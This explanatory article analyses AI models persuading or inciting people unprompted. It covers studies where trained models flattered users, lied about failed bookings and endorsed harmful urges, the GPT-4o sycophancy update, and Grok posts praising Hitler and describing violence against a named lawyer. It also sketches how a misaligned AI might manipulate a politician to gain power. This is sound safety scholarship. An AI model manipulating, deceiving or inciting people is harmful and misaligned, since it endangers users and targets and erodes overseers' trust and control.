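# Mass persuasion and incitement by deployed AI models acting without human approval

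## What counts as persuasion or incitement that no human approved?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to write ordinary language by training on vast amounts of text. People ask them for advice, news, company and help at work, and some of those conversations change what people believe or do. Much of the worry about this concerns human misuse, such as a government using a model to write propaganda or a swindler using one to write emails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for instance, deals mainly with misuse in its discussion of manipulation. But a model in public use could also persuade large numbers of people that someone has wronged them, or urge them to harm that person, without anyone responsible for the model asking for it.

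Deployed AI models already have a very large audience. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) specifies that this is a monthly count. Many people use both products, so the combined audience is smaller than 2.2 billion, but each company alone reaches roughly one in eight people worldwide, or slightly more.

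Suppose one of these chatbots starts telling users that the director of a national pensions office has wronged them. It tells a woman who asks why her payment is late that he held it back on purpose. It gives a man the cheap soup recipe he wants, then adds a sentence blaming the director for his need to economise. It tells someone already furious with the office that his anger is justified, and that men like the director only stop when somebody stops them. Millions of these conversations take place in a week, all different, and each user sees only their own.

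The chatbot in this story is a deployed model, meaning that the public or customers already use it. It spreads a grievance, which is the belief that an identifiable person or group has done wrong and deserves opposition or punishment. Many grievances are justified, and a director who really did hold back pensions ought to face one. Judging the case therefore requires knowing more than whether people came away with a grievance. It also requires knowing how the model brought them to it, what it urged them to do, and whether anyone had approved that.

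### Persuasion, manipulation and incitement

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, such as a threat of violence, and exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. The paper defines rational persuasion as giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It defines manipulation as exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's ability to decide for themselves. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) illustrates the difference with one model that supplies the facts for a decision about your health and another that uses fear to push you into a bad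 one.

Output counts as persuasive if it is likely to "shape, reinforce, or change" people's beliefs, behaviour or preferences, so reinforcing a belief that someone already holds is enough. The definitions describe the output and its likely effect, and do not require the model to have intended that effect. Many accounts of manipulation between humans do require intent. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, explain that this requirement is hard to apply to language models because researchers disagree about whether such systems have beliefs or intentions. One alternative is to look at where the behaviour came from. A model may produce persuasive text because its training data contained examples of it, because a later stage of training rewarded it for persuading, or because instructions in the conversation call for it. Jones and Bergen point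 out that dropping intent altogether blurs the difference between a stray falsehood and one that a model produces selectively, when a reward or an instruction favours it.

Definitions still differ on whether manipulation requires intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) builds on the 2024 definitions but describes manipulation as "deliberately" getting around a person's capacity to reason. For a model that nobody instructed, a definition without intent is more practical because an investigator can apply it to a transcript.

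Manipulation can wrong the person it targets even when it fails. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore separate process harm, which is damage to someone's autonomy, from outcome harm, which even honest persuasion can cause. Akbulut and colleagues apply this distinction by measuring propensity, or how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, or how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, more frequent manipulation was not reliably associated with greater success.

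Incitement means urging or encouraging people to commit violence or another crime, though the legal tests are narrower. Incitement depends on what a message calls for and manipulation on how it influences people, so either can occur without the other. If the chatbot presents accurate evidence against the director and then recommends attacking him, it has incited people, arguably without manipulating them. Using invented figures to frighten pensioners into signing a petition is manipulation but not incitement.

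### A true report, an angry user and a joke

Real conversations are rarely this easy to classify. Suppose the director did hold payments back, an audit found that he had, and the chatbot reports this in angry language but using only true sentences. The anger alone does not make the report manipulative, because El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account, and someone whose pension is missing has a reason to be angry. But their catalogue of persuasive techniques also includes cherry-picking, stirring up negative emotions and scapegoating, and a report can do all three without a false sentence. If the audit also found that parliament had halved the office's budget, and the chatbot leaves that out, readers will blame one man for a failure that had several causes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about exposing manipulative tactics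 in language models, makes the related point that emotional framing can sway a judgement independently of the argument's merits.

Jones and Bergen doubt that any clear line exists, and their example is the selective use of facts. Akbulut and colleagues offer something close to a test when they write that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. By that test, the chatbot persuaded the pensioner fairly if she would be just as angry at the director after reading the whole audit, but not if she would then be angry at parliament instead. Even a completely fair account is unprompted persuasion, an attempt to change someone's mind that nobody instructed the model to make, when the chatbot adds it to a soup recipe.

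Agreement is harder to judge because the user already held the belief. The furious man types that the director is a thief, and the chatbot agrees. Language models tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy, so the chatbot might also have agreed if he had called the director a hero. Reinforcing a belief still counts as persuasion under the 2024 definition, and a man who leaves a conversation more certain than he entered it has changed. The chatbot can truthfully say that it makes sense to be angry about missing money, whatever the director did. But if it says that the director stole the money when it has no evidence of theft, it misrepresents what it knows, and its sympathy becomes manipulation. If the man then writes that he would like to hurt the director and the chatbot keeps agreeing, it is encouraging him, which is incitement even though the idea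 was entirely his.

Suppose a user asks, half laughing, what anyone can do about the director, and the model replies with a joke about violence. If a human had made the joke, one would ask what they meant. Asking that about a model reopens the dispute over intentions, so the joke has to be judged by its likely reading in context, including the tone so far, whether earlier replies were serious, and whether the joke contains anything a person could act on. By that standard, most such jokes are not incitement. But the standard works less well for a hundred million listeners than for one, and a model that keeps making these jokes can still be dangerous even if none of them is incitement in its own conversation. If a hundred million people got a similar joke and one in a million took it as an instruction, a hundred people would have done so. They would not be a random sample. Many would be susceptible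 users, people much more likely than average to act on a model's urging because of illness, isolation, dependence or a grievance they already hold.

### Who could have approved it

Three parties can give a deployed model instructions. The developer trains it and sets its general rules. The operator builds it into a product, usually with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the model receives before any user speaks to it. OpenAI is both the developer and the operator of ChatGPT. The user talks to the model. Persuasion happens without human approval when none of these parties, acting within their authority, asked for it or agreed to it.

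A user who asks for the strongest case against the pensions director has agreed to read it, but cannot agree on anyone else's behalf. An engineer who secretly adds a political instruction to the system prompt has access to the prompt but no authority to approve the change. Silence is not approval either, but the definition is harder to apply when persuasion results from training that someone approved. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to keep people talking, and shared outrage turns out to do that. Nobody approved a campaign against the director, but somebody approved the training that led to it. This is plausible, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to multiple studies in which products that developers had optimised for engagement, including some AI companions, reinforced harmful beliefs or encouraged dangerous acts. It seems right to call such persuasion unapproved,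 because no one chose its content, but that should not excuse the company.

Similarly, a human can approve a goal without approving the means. In one condition of the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the model was given a covert goal and told not to deceive, with no direction to use manipulative tactics. Any manipulation that followed was unrequested, but a human had ordered the persuasion itself. We can therefore learn something from that condition about how a model argues once it has a side, but not whether it would pick a side unasked.

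That last situation is the purest case because nobody asked for the attempt, which comes from tendencies that training left in the model. The agent called MJ Rathbun, which published an attack on a volunteer programmer in February 2026, may be an example.

Unapproved persuasion or incitement can also result from tampering, when someone without authority changes a model's instructions and the model follows them. The company xAI gave this explanation for an episode with its chatbot Grok in May 2025. Such cases belong here because the developer, the operator and the users did not approve the change, and for them the behaviour starts as abruptly as it would after a fault in training. One could still object that tampering is ordinary misuse, since a human is behind it.

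In amplification, the user supplies the idea and the model strengthens it, as with the furious man. Responsibility is hardest to apportion here, because nobody can know how the man's week would have gone without the chatbot. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a Belgian man who died by suicide after talking for six weeks with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him. They give the case as an example of persuasion by a system that nobody had explicitly designed to persuade.

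If a political party or a private enemy of the director instead uses a model to influence pensioners, a human has ordered the campaign. That is misuse in the usual sense, harm that people intentionally use AI to cause, and it falls outside the subject however much of the work the model does. Because the pensioner might read the same sentence in all of these cases, investigators need the edit history of the system prompt, the earlier part of the conversation, and a sample of what other users got to tell the cases apart.

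### Private chats, public posts and agents

Everything in the pensions story happens in private conversation. A model can reach the whole user base this way, one person at a time, and only that person and the company holding the records can see each conversation. Private conversation also allows the closest tailoring. El-Sayed and colleagues stress that a chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply and, over a long exchange, shift someone's view in steps too small to notice. Jones and Bergen add that it can ask questions, store the answers, and present an entirely different narrative to each user on the same topic. It is less certain how much tailoring adds to persuasion, and they cite studies in which tailored political messages had only a limited advantage over generic ones.

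Some models also run accounts on social networks. A public post reaches the account's followers and anyone else the platform shows it to, and mostly they all see the same words. Journalists, rivals and lawyers can read it too, so a faulty post is embarrassing and comparatively easy to catch.

Agents are models that can act through tools over many steps, for example by publishing articles or sending email. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its agents could now take on "ongoing responsibilities". One agent will usually reach far fewer people than a popular chatbot, but it can reach people who never chose to talk to an AI, such as the director's neighbours or his employer, and it can look up details about him before it writes to them. Anyone can find a blog post, but only the recipient knows about an email, and they may not realise that a machine wrote it. A chatbot that searches the web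 could also find an agent's article and repeat the accusation in private to someone who asked about pensions.

Human agitators have long been able to reach millions by broadcast, but everyone, including their opponents, hears the same speech. To persuade people individually, an agitator needs canvassers, some of whom soften the message, refuse to deliver it, or go to the newspapers. With a chatbot, the same model handles every conversation, so a single fault can repeat everywhere at once, in every language, from the day of an update. The fault may not appear in every conversation, because replies depend on context and partly on chance, and the less often it appears, the harder it is to find. The developer can correct every copy it runs at the same time, but only after someone notices the fault.

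Mass persuasion is hard to notice in private chats, which leave no public trace. El-Sayed and colleagues regard AI persuasion as a new kind of risk partly because humans do not review such a vast number of conversations. Users are also badly placed to notice. A man who has read in a chat that the director robbed him does not know that his neighbour read it too, so when she agrees with him, he will probably take it as independent confirmation.

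## Why would a model try to persuade people when nobody asked it to?

The pensions chatbot would turn on the director only if something made blaming him a likelier reply than simply helping. It may have learned in training that users enjoy hearing whom to blame, or training for an unrelated job may have changed how it argues. Somebody may have edited its instructions, or it may have a goal of its own that the director's downfall would serve. Experiments and one very large incident support the two training explanations, and nobody doubts that instructions change what a model writes. The support for a model having its own goal is still almost entirely argument.

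### Rewarding a model for approval

Developers usually build a chatbot in stages. The model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it, and then learns to imitate example conversations. After that, the model writes replies, and the developers score them and adjust the model so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more common. Researchers call this last stage reinforcement learning and the score the reward. Some of the reward can come from users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply.

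A thumbs-up records how somebody felt about a reply. Better answers often earn one, but so may flattering the user, concealing a failure, or telling the user that someone else is to blame for their troubles. Training adjusts the model towards whatever earned the rating, without distinguishing between these. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) state in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training a system to maximise a reward gives it an incentive to influence the source of that reward, here a person, by any means it can. The model doesn't have to want anything for this to happen. Replies vary by chance, the ones that happen to flatter score a little higher, and after enough rounds of training the model usually writes flattery.

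Williams and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Language models rather than real people played the users and rated the replies, starting from about 128,000 invented situations. Some users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, some asked for a booking that failed without their knowledge, some asked whether to do something risky, and some talked about politics. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged the urges, reported bookings that did not exist, played down the risks and agreed with extreme political views. When one simulated user suggested that social change sometimes needs violence, the trained model agreed and praised Stalin.

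In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible. Only a small share, labelled "gameable", still approved when the chatbot endorsed something harmful, and their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on it. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to endorse harmful behaviour with them and to advise everyone else properly. If two users in a hundred like harmful validation and the rest dislike it, a model that validates everybody pleases two people, and one that validates nobody pleases ninety-eight. A model can please all hundred only if it can tell the two groups apart, so training rewards it for using any clue that separates them.

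In a pair of examples similar to the pensions story, a restaurant owner has shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. When his profile described him as receptive to feedback about his anger, the trained model offered to help him explore its causes. When the profile described him as believing that the chatbot's advice was infallible, the same model told him, without being instructed to, that his staff and family were weak and incompetent and that his stress was their fault.

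Attempts to fix the model had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data improved its scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up three quarters of the training material. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about successful bookings and began talking users out of booking at all. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) compared the process to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after each fix. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change, and missed it entirely when few users were gameable.

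These results come from a simulation whose designers stated users' weaknesses explicitly in the user profiles and rewarded the model for exploiting them. They show that a model can learn through training to find and use such a weakness where one exists, but not how many real people have one or how easily a model could recognise those people.

### The GPT-4o update

About five months later, a model in public use went wrong in a similar way after OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to how recent the data was. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered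 users, but it was also "fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and confirming their doubts.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it before release liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it went with the users' opinion over the testers'. User approval had therefore helped both to shape the model and to decide whether to release it. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

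The incident shows that a model that encourages anger without being asked can get through a leading company's checks and reach a mass audience within two days. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The thumbs-up reward was probably one of several contributors.

### What later work found

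Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, deliberately tried something similar at Meta. Users of its chatbot can leave a heart on a message, and they do so for roughly one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict those hearts, used it to train several versions of the chatbot, and compared them on live users. The version trained hardest to earn hearts collected 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16% and its safety score also dropped. Its tone became bubblier, and it said goodbye too often, in 2.8% of replies compared with 0.7% before, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. This is the mechanism that Williams and colleagues described, working on real people. More worryingly, the reward model gave low scores to some proper refusals, since people rarely love being refused. Han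 and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to counter that.

A model that posts in public also has an audience to please. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on the preferences of simulated voters and social media users, and instructed the models to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric in one model's campaign messages rose from about 27% to 30%, and disinformation in its social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the other model's posts, disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The effect was uneven and mostly small. Humans had asked the models to win people over, so only the falsehoods were unrequested.

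Users sometimes reward replies that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations with a marked potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were much lower where people had acted on the chatbot's words and then regretted it, which suggests that people give lower ratings when they notice the harm. The paper also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the share that were harmful. So raw ratings tend to favour harmful replies, and a more careful reward can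 remove most of that bias but does not create a preference for harmless ones.

Models may also learn much of their sycophancy before they are trained on human approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. After the models had learned from example conversations, but before they were trained on human preferences, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of the level measured after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Evidence from earlier in training is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one team found sycophancy in models that had only their initial training, but that the result did not replicate on OpenAI's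 models. Yang and colleagues studied preference training on prepared pairs of replies, not on live ratings from a chatbot's own users, so their result does not rule out the thumbs-up signal as a cause in the GPT-4o case. But it means a developer who discarded every rating would probably still have a sycophantic model.

Approval training teaches a model to suit each reply to its reader, so the model is more likely to encourage many users' private grievances than to promote a single campaign. Those grievances can still converge on one person if many users already dislike him. Barnes (2021) expected roughly this in *Risks from AI persuasion*, warning that training on naive customer feedback would tend to produce systems that reinforce people's current beliefs and lock in their misconceptions.

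### Side effects of narrow training

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a small set of examples to prepare it for a job such as selling goods or keeping people company. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could make a model persuade people without being told to. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, and 600 claims of six kinds: harmless facts, harmless opinions, conspiracy theories, controversial questions, claims that would undermine human control (for example, that AI should be free of legal constraints), and claims that nearly everyone regards as harmful. A simulated user expressed doubt about a claim, and a language model judged whether the reply tried to win the user over, but not whether it would succeed.

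Chang and colleagues first tried steering. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can identify a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait and add it while the model runs, without changing the model itself. The team did this for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and also built a direction for persuasion from 36 pairs of examples. The steered models displayed the traits but did not consistently try to persuade more often. When the team steered single layers, the notable increase was in the model steered towards making things up, where persuasion attempts on conspiracy theories rose from 24% to 28%. Attempts on several other kinds of claim fell slightly. No steered model argued for the plainly harmful claims.

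Fine-tuning, which alters the model itself, had much larger effects. The researchers trained one version on examples of malicious replies and another on human-approved subject matter that looks innocent: a published collection of arguments about 56 uncontroversial claims, from which they had removed all 280 deceptive arguments.

| Share of claims for which the model tried to persuade the user | Original model | After malicious examples | After harmless persuasion |
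|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 70% | 59% |
| Undermining human control | 25% | 59% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful claims | 0% | 82% | 4% |

After training on the malicious examples, the model's attempts to persuade people of harmless facts fell from 91% to 6%, so it had apparently come to prefer arguing for falsehoods. After training on the harmless examples, attempts rose for every kind of claim except controversial ones, where they stayed almost level at 77% against 78%. For harmless opinions, they rose from 59% to 72%. The model also became more persuasive in intent on harmful topics, though its training examples were harmless. When a simulated user condemned kidnapping and torture, this version replied that it disagreed and that such measures might sometimes be necessary.

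The 4% for plainly harmful claims represents a handful of conversations, about four if the 600 claims divide evenly, from one training run of one small model. The rise on conspiracy theories is too large to dismiss as easily. The test may even understate the change, because it counts only arguments for a claim, so a model that argued hard against a conspiracy theory would score zero. But each conversation was already about the claim in question, so the test doesn't show whether a model would bring up the pensions director when a user asks for a soup recipe.

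The malicious version is related to emergent misalignment, a wider phenomenon in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the much larger Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial material raised its rate of misaligned answers to other questions from zero to 40.7%. The OECD's *AI Misalignment Leads to Harmful and Violent Outputs in Language Models* summarises a study in *Nature* in which models such as GPT-4o produced output inciting violence after training on unethical tasks.

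Researchers disagree about why the damage spreads. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation. Fine-tuning may strengthen a villainous character that the model had already learned. The model may learn the intentions that the examples imply, so that careless financial advice teaches it to act like an adviser who does not care. Or the mechanics of training may be the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempted replication by Schreiber and Goldstein that found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly at the largest sizes. This is only limited reassurance, because the most widely used chatbots are large.

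A developer would surely notice a chatbot that gave a bad answer four times in ten. A deployed model is more likely to have a milder form of the problem, such as a slightly greater readiness to argue for conspiracy theories, or a form that appears only in certain contexts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes an example of the context-dependent form, from work by Dubiński and colleagues on three remedies in production use. The remedies made misalignment rarer, but particular triggers, including innocent prompts, could still produce it.

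### Altered or badly written instructions

Changing a system prompt requires no training, and the change can reach all of the product's users almost at once. OpenAI relied on this in April 2025, when its Sunday night prompt edit reduced much of the model's sycophancy before the company began restoring the old model. A bad edit, such as the one xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour, can reach users just as quickly.

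The model receives the prompt as text and usually cannot independently check who wrote it or whether they had the authority to. A badly written prompt can do similar damage without any intruder. An operator who wants a lively chatbot might, with football in mind, tell it to hold strong opinions and never back down. The model might then take the same manner with the pensions director, a target the operator never approved. The instructions behind the agent MJ Rathbun may have had a similar effect.

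An edited system prompt is the cause that best fits a campaign against a single person, because one sentence in the prompt can put the same name and accusation before every user. Approval training, by contrast, adapts the message to what each user already thinks. A prompt edit is also the easiest cause to confirm, since it will appear in the prompt's edit history. It affects only the product that uses the prompt, so if several companies build on one model, an edit by one of them doesn't affect the others' users.

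Instructions do not control a model completely. In the booking experiments by Williams and colleagues, the trained model announced a successful booking even though the error message included an explicit instruction not to give false information. Training can also protect the public by making a model refuse prompts to incite people, but it is doubtful how reliably it does so. Kowal and colleagues, whose test Chang and colleagues adapted, found that both open and proprietary models frequently tried to persuade people on harmful topics when told to.

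### Persuasion as a strategy

Unlike the causes above, the strategic explanation requires the model to have an aim. It supposes that the model is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those its developers intended, and predicts that the model would try to win people over or set them against each other because this would help it. The explanation builds on the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) that highly capable agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have reasons to seek power over humans as a means to their other goals. Barnes includes manipulation among the tools that such an agent might use. A later essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, assumes that an AI is already trying to mislead people and examines whether it would succeed.

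The arguments in Barnes and the later essay extend easily to recruiting human allies or causing political disorder, though neither makes that case itself. Allies could oppose restrictions on the model or give it access it lacks. A society busy quarrelling might be slower to notice a problem and agree on what to do about it.

Such a plan requires a model with a goal that lasts beyond one conversation. Training can leave tendencies that nobody chose, but a habit of flattering people is far from a goal that the model would pursue by whatever means worked. Williams and colleagues looked into this by letting their trained models write out their reasoning before replying. Some passages were consistent with scheming, but most rationalized whatever behavior training had rewarded. In an example that Carroll quotes, the model describes encouraging a man's drug use as its duty as a therapist.

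If a model did have such a goal, influencing people would probably be useful to it, since people can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. It would also need to plan. Barnes pointed out that persuading someone over minutes or hours takes far less planning than acting in the world over months or years, so persuasive models might well arrive before strategic ones. A model can therefore be good at changing minds without having a longer-term plan for using that influence.

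The weakest step in the argument is from useful influence to mass grievance. Disorder could interrupt the electricity and the supply of chips on which the model depends. A campaign aimed at millions of people also produces millions of transcripts, any of which a user might show to a journalist, and exposure could lead to the shutdown the model was trying to prevent. In the later essay's main example, an AI spends a month persuading one busy politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. It selects the evidence, shapes a think tank's report and amplifies angry letters from constituents, some of them real. This does stir up a grievance against a particular person, but the intended audience is tiny. A careful strategist would probably prefer that to rousing the public, unless it needed public opinion for something specific, such as defeating a law.

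The persuasion also has to work. Barnes had doubts, because evolution should have made humans hard for strangers to manipulate and because political canvassing has small effects. Barnes gave a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would become possible at least a year before long-range strategic planning, and called the figure very made-up. Highly competent persuasion meant an AI that about half of people would come to trust above other sources, even after a warning that it might be lying. The later essay puts less weight on eloquence. Its AI has been right so often, and filters so much of what the politician reads, that the politician reasonably believes it by habit. One commenter objected that human technical advisers are often biased too, and that democracies have survived them. The author replied that those advisers reached fewer decision-makers, who still did most of the important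 thinking themselves. The commenter was eventually willing to accept the danger for sufficiently capable systems, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong name for it because the trouble would come from people deferring to a competent adviser. That seems right, and it means the argument depends on how much people delegate as well as on how well models argue.

A large-scale plan would also need coordination and concealment. The later essay concedes that mass persuasion is harder when copies of a model share no memory, though they might coordinate through shared documents. Copies with the same goal might also act alike without communicating. Rival AIs could expose the lies, but according to the essay, they probably wouldn't always be able or inclined to.

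There is no public evidence of a deployed model following a plan of this kind. The closest thing to a large search is the main part of the study by Sharma and colleagues, which used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. When Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, it most often did so by agreeing with them, and most of those users had sought the validation. Outright fabrication was rare. These findings fit sycophancy much better than strategy. However, the researchers were not looking for plans, and they examined each conversation separately, so they could not have seen a pattern that emerged only across many users.

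## Which deployed models have already spread grievances or attacked a named person?

Nobody has caught a deployed model carrying out a planned campaign, but several have spread grievances or attacked people without any sign of a plan. The chatbot Grok did so twice in 2025 on the social network X. The agent MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer in February 2026. Some users of GPT-4o came to believe that it was a conscious being with rights, and began to publicise its cause.

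### Grok and "white genocide", May 2025

Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. Anyone on X can tag Grok in a conversation, and it replies publicly. *Asking Grok* (2026) dates this arrangement to 7 March 2025 and draws on a sample of 452,045 of Grok's replies from then until 28 May, which means Grok posted at least 5,400 replies a day on average. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a paper on sexual images that users made with Grok, summarises an earlier study of 41,000 exchanges in which people mostly wanted information, a fact-check or help in a debate, and many treated Grok as a referee.

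On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) gives the example of a user who asked whether a claim about a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate. Grok replied about the supposed "white genocide" of South African farmers and did not mention baseball. Talking Points Memo's *Grok's 'White Genocide' Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized* lists Medicaid, HBO Max and the new pope among the other subjects that drew such replies. There is no evidence that South Africa has organised or sponsored killings of white farmers. The reply about the pitcher called the genocide claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts had rejected it, but describing a debunked claim as debated makes it look more respectable than it is. The reply did not accuse any individual or urge any action.

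xAI gave its explanation the next day. According to the statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company added, in a passage that Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes, that the change had bypassed its review process. The computer scientists who wrote the Talking Points Memo article report that independent researchers got similar replies from a model by adding an instruction to treat the genocide claims as true, which fits xAI's account.

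Outsiders cannot check whether the change was unauthorised. Musk had voiced similar views in public, so some people have reason to doubt that it was. In February 2025, however, users had discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said that an employee had added it, thinking it would help, and that the company removed it once users pointed it out. If one employee could change Grok's instructions without approval in February, it is easier to believe that another did in May.

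The episode lasted between a few hours and a day before xAI reversed the change. At Grok's usual rate of posting, the change could have affected thousands of replies, each visible to anyone who opened the thread. In mid-May, Grok also wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. There is no public report of anyone acting on either set of posts.

### Grok's antisemitic and violent posts, July 2025

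Musk announced on 4 July 2025 that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend, the company changed Grok's system prompt, which it had begun publishing after the May incident. According to Czopek, the new version included instructions to assume that media viewpoints were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect."

On Tuesday 8 July, Grok began posting antisemitic replies that expressed a grievance against Jews and approved of murdering them. A troll account with a Jewish surname had insulted children who died in floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas, and Grok replied that people with such surnames kept turning up in "anti-white" activism. A user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, and Grok named Adolf Hitler. Another user asked why, and Grok described rounding people up and sending them to camps, which it called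 effective. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

The same day, Grok posted violent material about Will Stancil, a Minneapolis lawyer and political analyst who often argues with far-right accounts on X. In the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025), Stancil describes finding graphic accounts of his own rape and murder, along with advice on breaking into his home. Hundreds of users had asked for this material, and he had counted hundreds of such posts by the end of the day. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) puts the audience at millions of people, though that is probably how many could have seen the posts on X, not how many did.

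Users requested the posts about Stancil, so Grok did not pick him as a target. But those users had no authority to approve threats against him, and according to Stancil, Grok had refused such requests two days earlier. The company's changes must have removed whatever had been stopping it. The case is hard to classify, as the AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1198*, shows. According to its description, users prompted the posts, but its automated labels list the AI as the main cause and the harm as unintentional.

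xAI blamed a software fault. Its apology, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, attributed the posts to an update in the code that feeds the Grok account on X, separate from the language model itself, and said the update was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that, according to xAI, obsolete code in the update had made Grok "susceptible" to the X posts it was reading, including extremist ones. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant and "too eager to please". Stancil disagreed. He told a local television station, in remarks that TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk* repeats, that Musk had made a policy decision which predictably led to threats.

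Both accounts could be partly right. A model that copies the tone of a thread will write ugly things when extremists fill the thread, and an instruction to be politically incorrect makes it less likely to avoid them. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed that instruction on the Tuesday, so the company apparently suspected that it contributed. Grok wrote to Stancil that Musk's recent changes had loosened its filters, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, particularly when the model has just been told what to explain. On either account, people at xAI had approved a bolder manner, but there is no sign that any of them approved praise for Hitler or threats against Stancil.

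By early evening on the US east coast, Grok was posting that its earlier replies had been an error. xAI deleted many of them, took Grok offline for a time, and released a new version the next day. Stancil considered suing. Grok had also insulted Polish politicians and Turkey's president, and Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* reports that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content.

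There is no report that anybody attacked him, but he had reason to worry, since a gunman had killed the Minnesota politician Melissa Hortman and her husband less than a month before. He was afraid of the people asking the questions. He described a feeding frenzy with "a mob atmosphere", in which users kept pushing for something more extreme. This was possible because Grok replied in public rather than in private chats, so each user could see what the last one had got out of it and try to outdo that.

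### MJ Rathbun, February 2026

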